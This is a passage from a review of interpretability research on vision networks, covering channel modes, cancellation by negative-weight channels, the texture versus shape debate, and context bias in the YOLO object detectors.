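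Melander and colleagues next trained sparse autoencoders on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together, which they call modes. They did the same with activations for comparison. For each class, they took the mode most correlated with that class and either removed the mode's top channels or kept only those channels. The contribution modes were more reliable than the activation modes at identifying the channels a class needs. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

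Unlike many circuit tests, this one also measures the damage to other classes. However, the researchers found the modes on the same validation set they used for the test, so results on new photographs may be somewhat worse.

The modes can also mix parts of an object with things that accompany it. When the researchers mapped two modes for "violin" back to the pixels, the features included shiny wood and also hands, which often appear in pictures of violins.

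Melander and colleagues chose to analyse only positive contributions, so the modes leave out channels whose total contribution to the score is negative. A mode therefore doesn't show which features lower the score for a class.

### Opposite weights and the background

The pictures from adjoint inversion suggested that channels with negative weights help a classifier cancel the background. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested this on the 512 channels just before the class scores in a ResNet-18 trained on pet photographs.

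Shu divided the channels into those with positive and those with negative weights for the predicted class. With $U_+$ and $U_-$ for the change in score from each group, the measure of cancellation for one edit is

$$R = \frac{(U_+ + U_-)^2}{U_+^2 + U_-^2}$$

This value is 0 if the groups cancel completely, 1 if only one responds, and 2 if both change the score equally in the same direction. For each photograph, Shu made edits with material from four others, either in the background or on the animal.

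On 444 photographs, *R* averaged 0.906 for the background (95% confidence interval 0.868–0.944) and 1.089 for the animal (1.054–1.125). In a separate batch of 128 photographs, the averages were 0.858 and 1.122. Edits to the background therefore tend to cancel, while edits to the animal tend to add up.

The average cancellation is mild, though. A single edit would have an *R* of 0.906 if one group changed the score by 1 and the other by only −0.047. Results also varied a lot between photographs, and 178 of the 444 did not have a background ratio below 1.

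As a control, Shu kept each channel's contribution the same but randomly assigned the channels to two groups of the original sizes. The ratio for the real groups was on average 0.792 lower than for the random groups, so the random groups' ratio was about 1.70. This confirms that the result depends on the signs of the weights.

However, some of that gap would arise in almost any classifier. If an edit makes every channel more active, the channels with positive weights must raise the score and those with negative weights must lower it. Random groups contain both kinds of channel, so they will usually change the score in the same direction. The difference between background and animal is more informative because both results use the same grouping.

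Background information also seems to be spread across many channels before it reaches the last layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on birds, Shu blended natural textures into the background and divided the channels of an intermediate layer into four fixed blocks. Each block's response was much more similar to the remaining channels' response to the same photograph than to their response to another photograph with the same texture edit. This suggests that the network had not removed the background by that layer, although the comparison used 16 directions that covered 42% of the response.

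The network can still respond to the background when cancellation is stronger. When Shu heavily blurred the pet photographs, *R* for the background fell from 0.906 to 0.619, but the background's total effect on the score grew. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%.

### What circuits lose without the negative channels

A circuit with only positive channels can be more sensitive to the background than the full network. If a new background adds 4 to the score through the positive channels and subtracts 3 through the negative ones, the network's score rises by 1, but the circuit's rises by 4. Someone who finds background channels in the circuit might conclude that the network relies on the background, although the network's negative channels cancel most of their effect.

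Ranking by signed relevance and cross-layer attribution both carry this risk. Ranking by absolute contribution reduces it, but a small budget can still keep one channel and drop another that cancels it.

One could check for the problem by editing the backgrounds of some photographs and comparing the change in the circuit's score with the change in the full network's score. Accuracy on photographs of the target class would not reveal the problem, because the extra background evidence may raise that accuracy.

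A channel's role can also change with the classes being compared. In a vision transformer, Shu reduced one group of units' response to background edits by 10%. The edits then had a larger average effect on the choice between an American coot and a brambling, but a smaller one on the choice between a black swan and a ruffed grouse. The changes were tiny, about 0.0002 and 0.0001 in the difference between class scores. Still, they show that whether a group of units cancels the background depends on which classes the model is choosing between.

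### Texture and shape

Researchers disagree about whether ImageNet classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture or by shape. The dispute goes back to experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks usually classified these images by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks favour texture on a similar test with smaller images, but that networks also trained with language shift markedly towards shape.

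Cars are poorly suited to this test. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that cars and boats often have plain metal surfaces, which makes their texture hard to recognise. They prefer classes with a distinctive texture, such as cheetahs and strawberries, or a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test because the added textures also contain colours and bits of shape. The textures also cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more of the picture. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed the image while preserving strong edges to remove texture, and cut it into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape.

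A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% after a 3 by 3 shuffle, but only 28% after a 6 by 6 shuffle, compared with 76% for people and 62% for a ResNet-50 with modern training. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the shape of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the changes may not be equally severe. A fine shuffle could lower accuracy more simply because it destroys more of what distinguishes the classes. They therefore measure the damage with fixed, hand-designed image features. For these features, *J* is the spread between the averages of different classes divided by the spread within classes, and the damage is

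$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If a change halves this ratio, for example, the damage is 0.5. When the researchers compared blurring with a smooth distortion of the image at similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. They interpret this as a sign of stronger reliance on texture.

This correction is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a gentler distortion, so the different conclusion may come partly from the new way of disrupting shape. Blurring the image to remove texture also damages edges. In their own check, it reduced a measure of edge preservation to 0.567 of its original value. And two changes that damage hand-designed features equally may not necessarily do equal damage to the information a network uses.

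Both sets of results suggest that these networks need fine detail, such as a wheel's spokes, which could count as texture or local shape. The 83% after the coarse shuffle means that ResNet-50 didn't need the overall arrangement for most photographs, on average over 16 kinds of object. Such a shuffle often breaks up arrangements like the car circuit's windows above wheels. InceptionV1's car channel may still favour that arrangement, since a channel can represent an arrangement that the final decision often doesn't require.

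### Networks that draw boxes

An object detector returns a class score and four coordinates for each box. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) applied a method called L-CRP to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. L-CRP treats each channel as a concept. The user chooses one box, and the method propagates relevance back from that box's class score alone. It can also produce a heatmap for a single channel by letting relevance through only that channel.

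Explaining each box separately matters when a picture contains several objects. A channel that responds to giraffe spots is active on every giraffe in the picture, but its relevance for one box is concentrated on the giraffe in that box. In both networks, zeroing the most relevant channels lowered the box's class score more than zeroing the most active ones.

To find channels that respond to the surroundings, Dreyer and colleagues calculate the share of a channel's positive relevance outside the box:

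$$C_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{box}} r_j^+(p;x)}{\sum_p r_j^+(p;x)}$$

where $r_j^+$ is the positive part of the heatmap for channel *j*. A score near 1 means that the channel mostly uses things outside the box. Background in the corners of the box counts as part of the object, so the score can miss some of the context.

There is strong evidence that YOLOv6 uses dogs to detect frisbees. Channels for dogs were relevant to its frisbee detections, and erasing the dog from one photograph made the network miss the frisbee. Zeroing the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. Zeroing the channels may have had a smaller effect than erasing the dog because other channels also carry information about the dog, or because the detection in the edited photograph was already uncertain.

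Surfboard detection similarly depends on channels for people. Removing them affected surfboard detections more than removing the surfboard channels affected detections of people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so a person is much better evidence for a surfboard than a surfboard is for a person.

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, describes a concept-based method, L-CRP, for finding such dependence on context. L-CRP doesn't produce a circuit diagram, although the relevance that one channel passes to another could serve as the strength of an edge. A brief search found no channel-to-channel circuits in YOLO, Faster R-CNN or DETR, three well-known families of detectors. Such circuits may exist but are evidently uncommon.

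A circuit for a box would also have to explain its coordinates, which L-CRP leaves out. Unlike a class score, a coordinate doesn't rise with the evidence for an object. A positive contribution to the left edge moves that edge to the right, which may make the box better or worse. Researchers would therefore need another measure of success, such as the overlap with the correct box. If an ablation moves the left edge of a correct box 100 pixels wide outwards by 20 pixels, the overlap falls to 100/120, or 83%, even if the class score stays the same.

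Ablation could also change which boxes the network returns. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes and keep the one with the highest score. After an ablation, a different box may score highest, and researchers would have to decide whether it is the same detection in a new place. If a picture contains several cars, they would have to decide this for each car.

Classifiers and detectors might also use different features. Channels that respond equally to small and large cars are useful for classification, but the strength of their response doesn't indicate a car's size. A box predictor has to get the size from other channels or from the positions where these channels are active, and a circuit that ends in a class score need not include that information.
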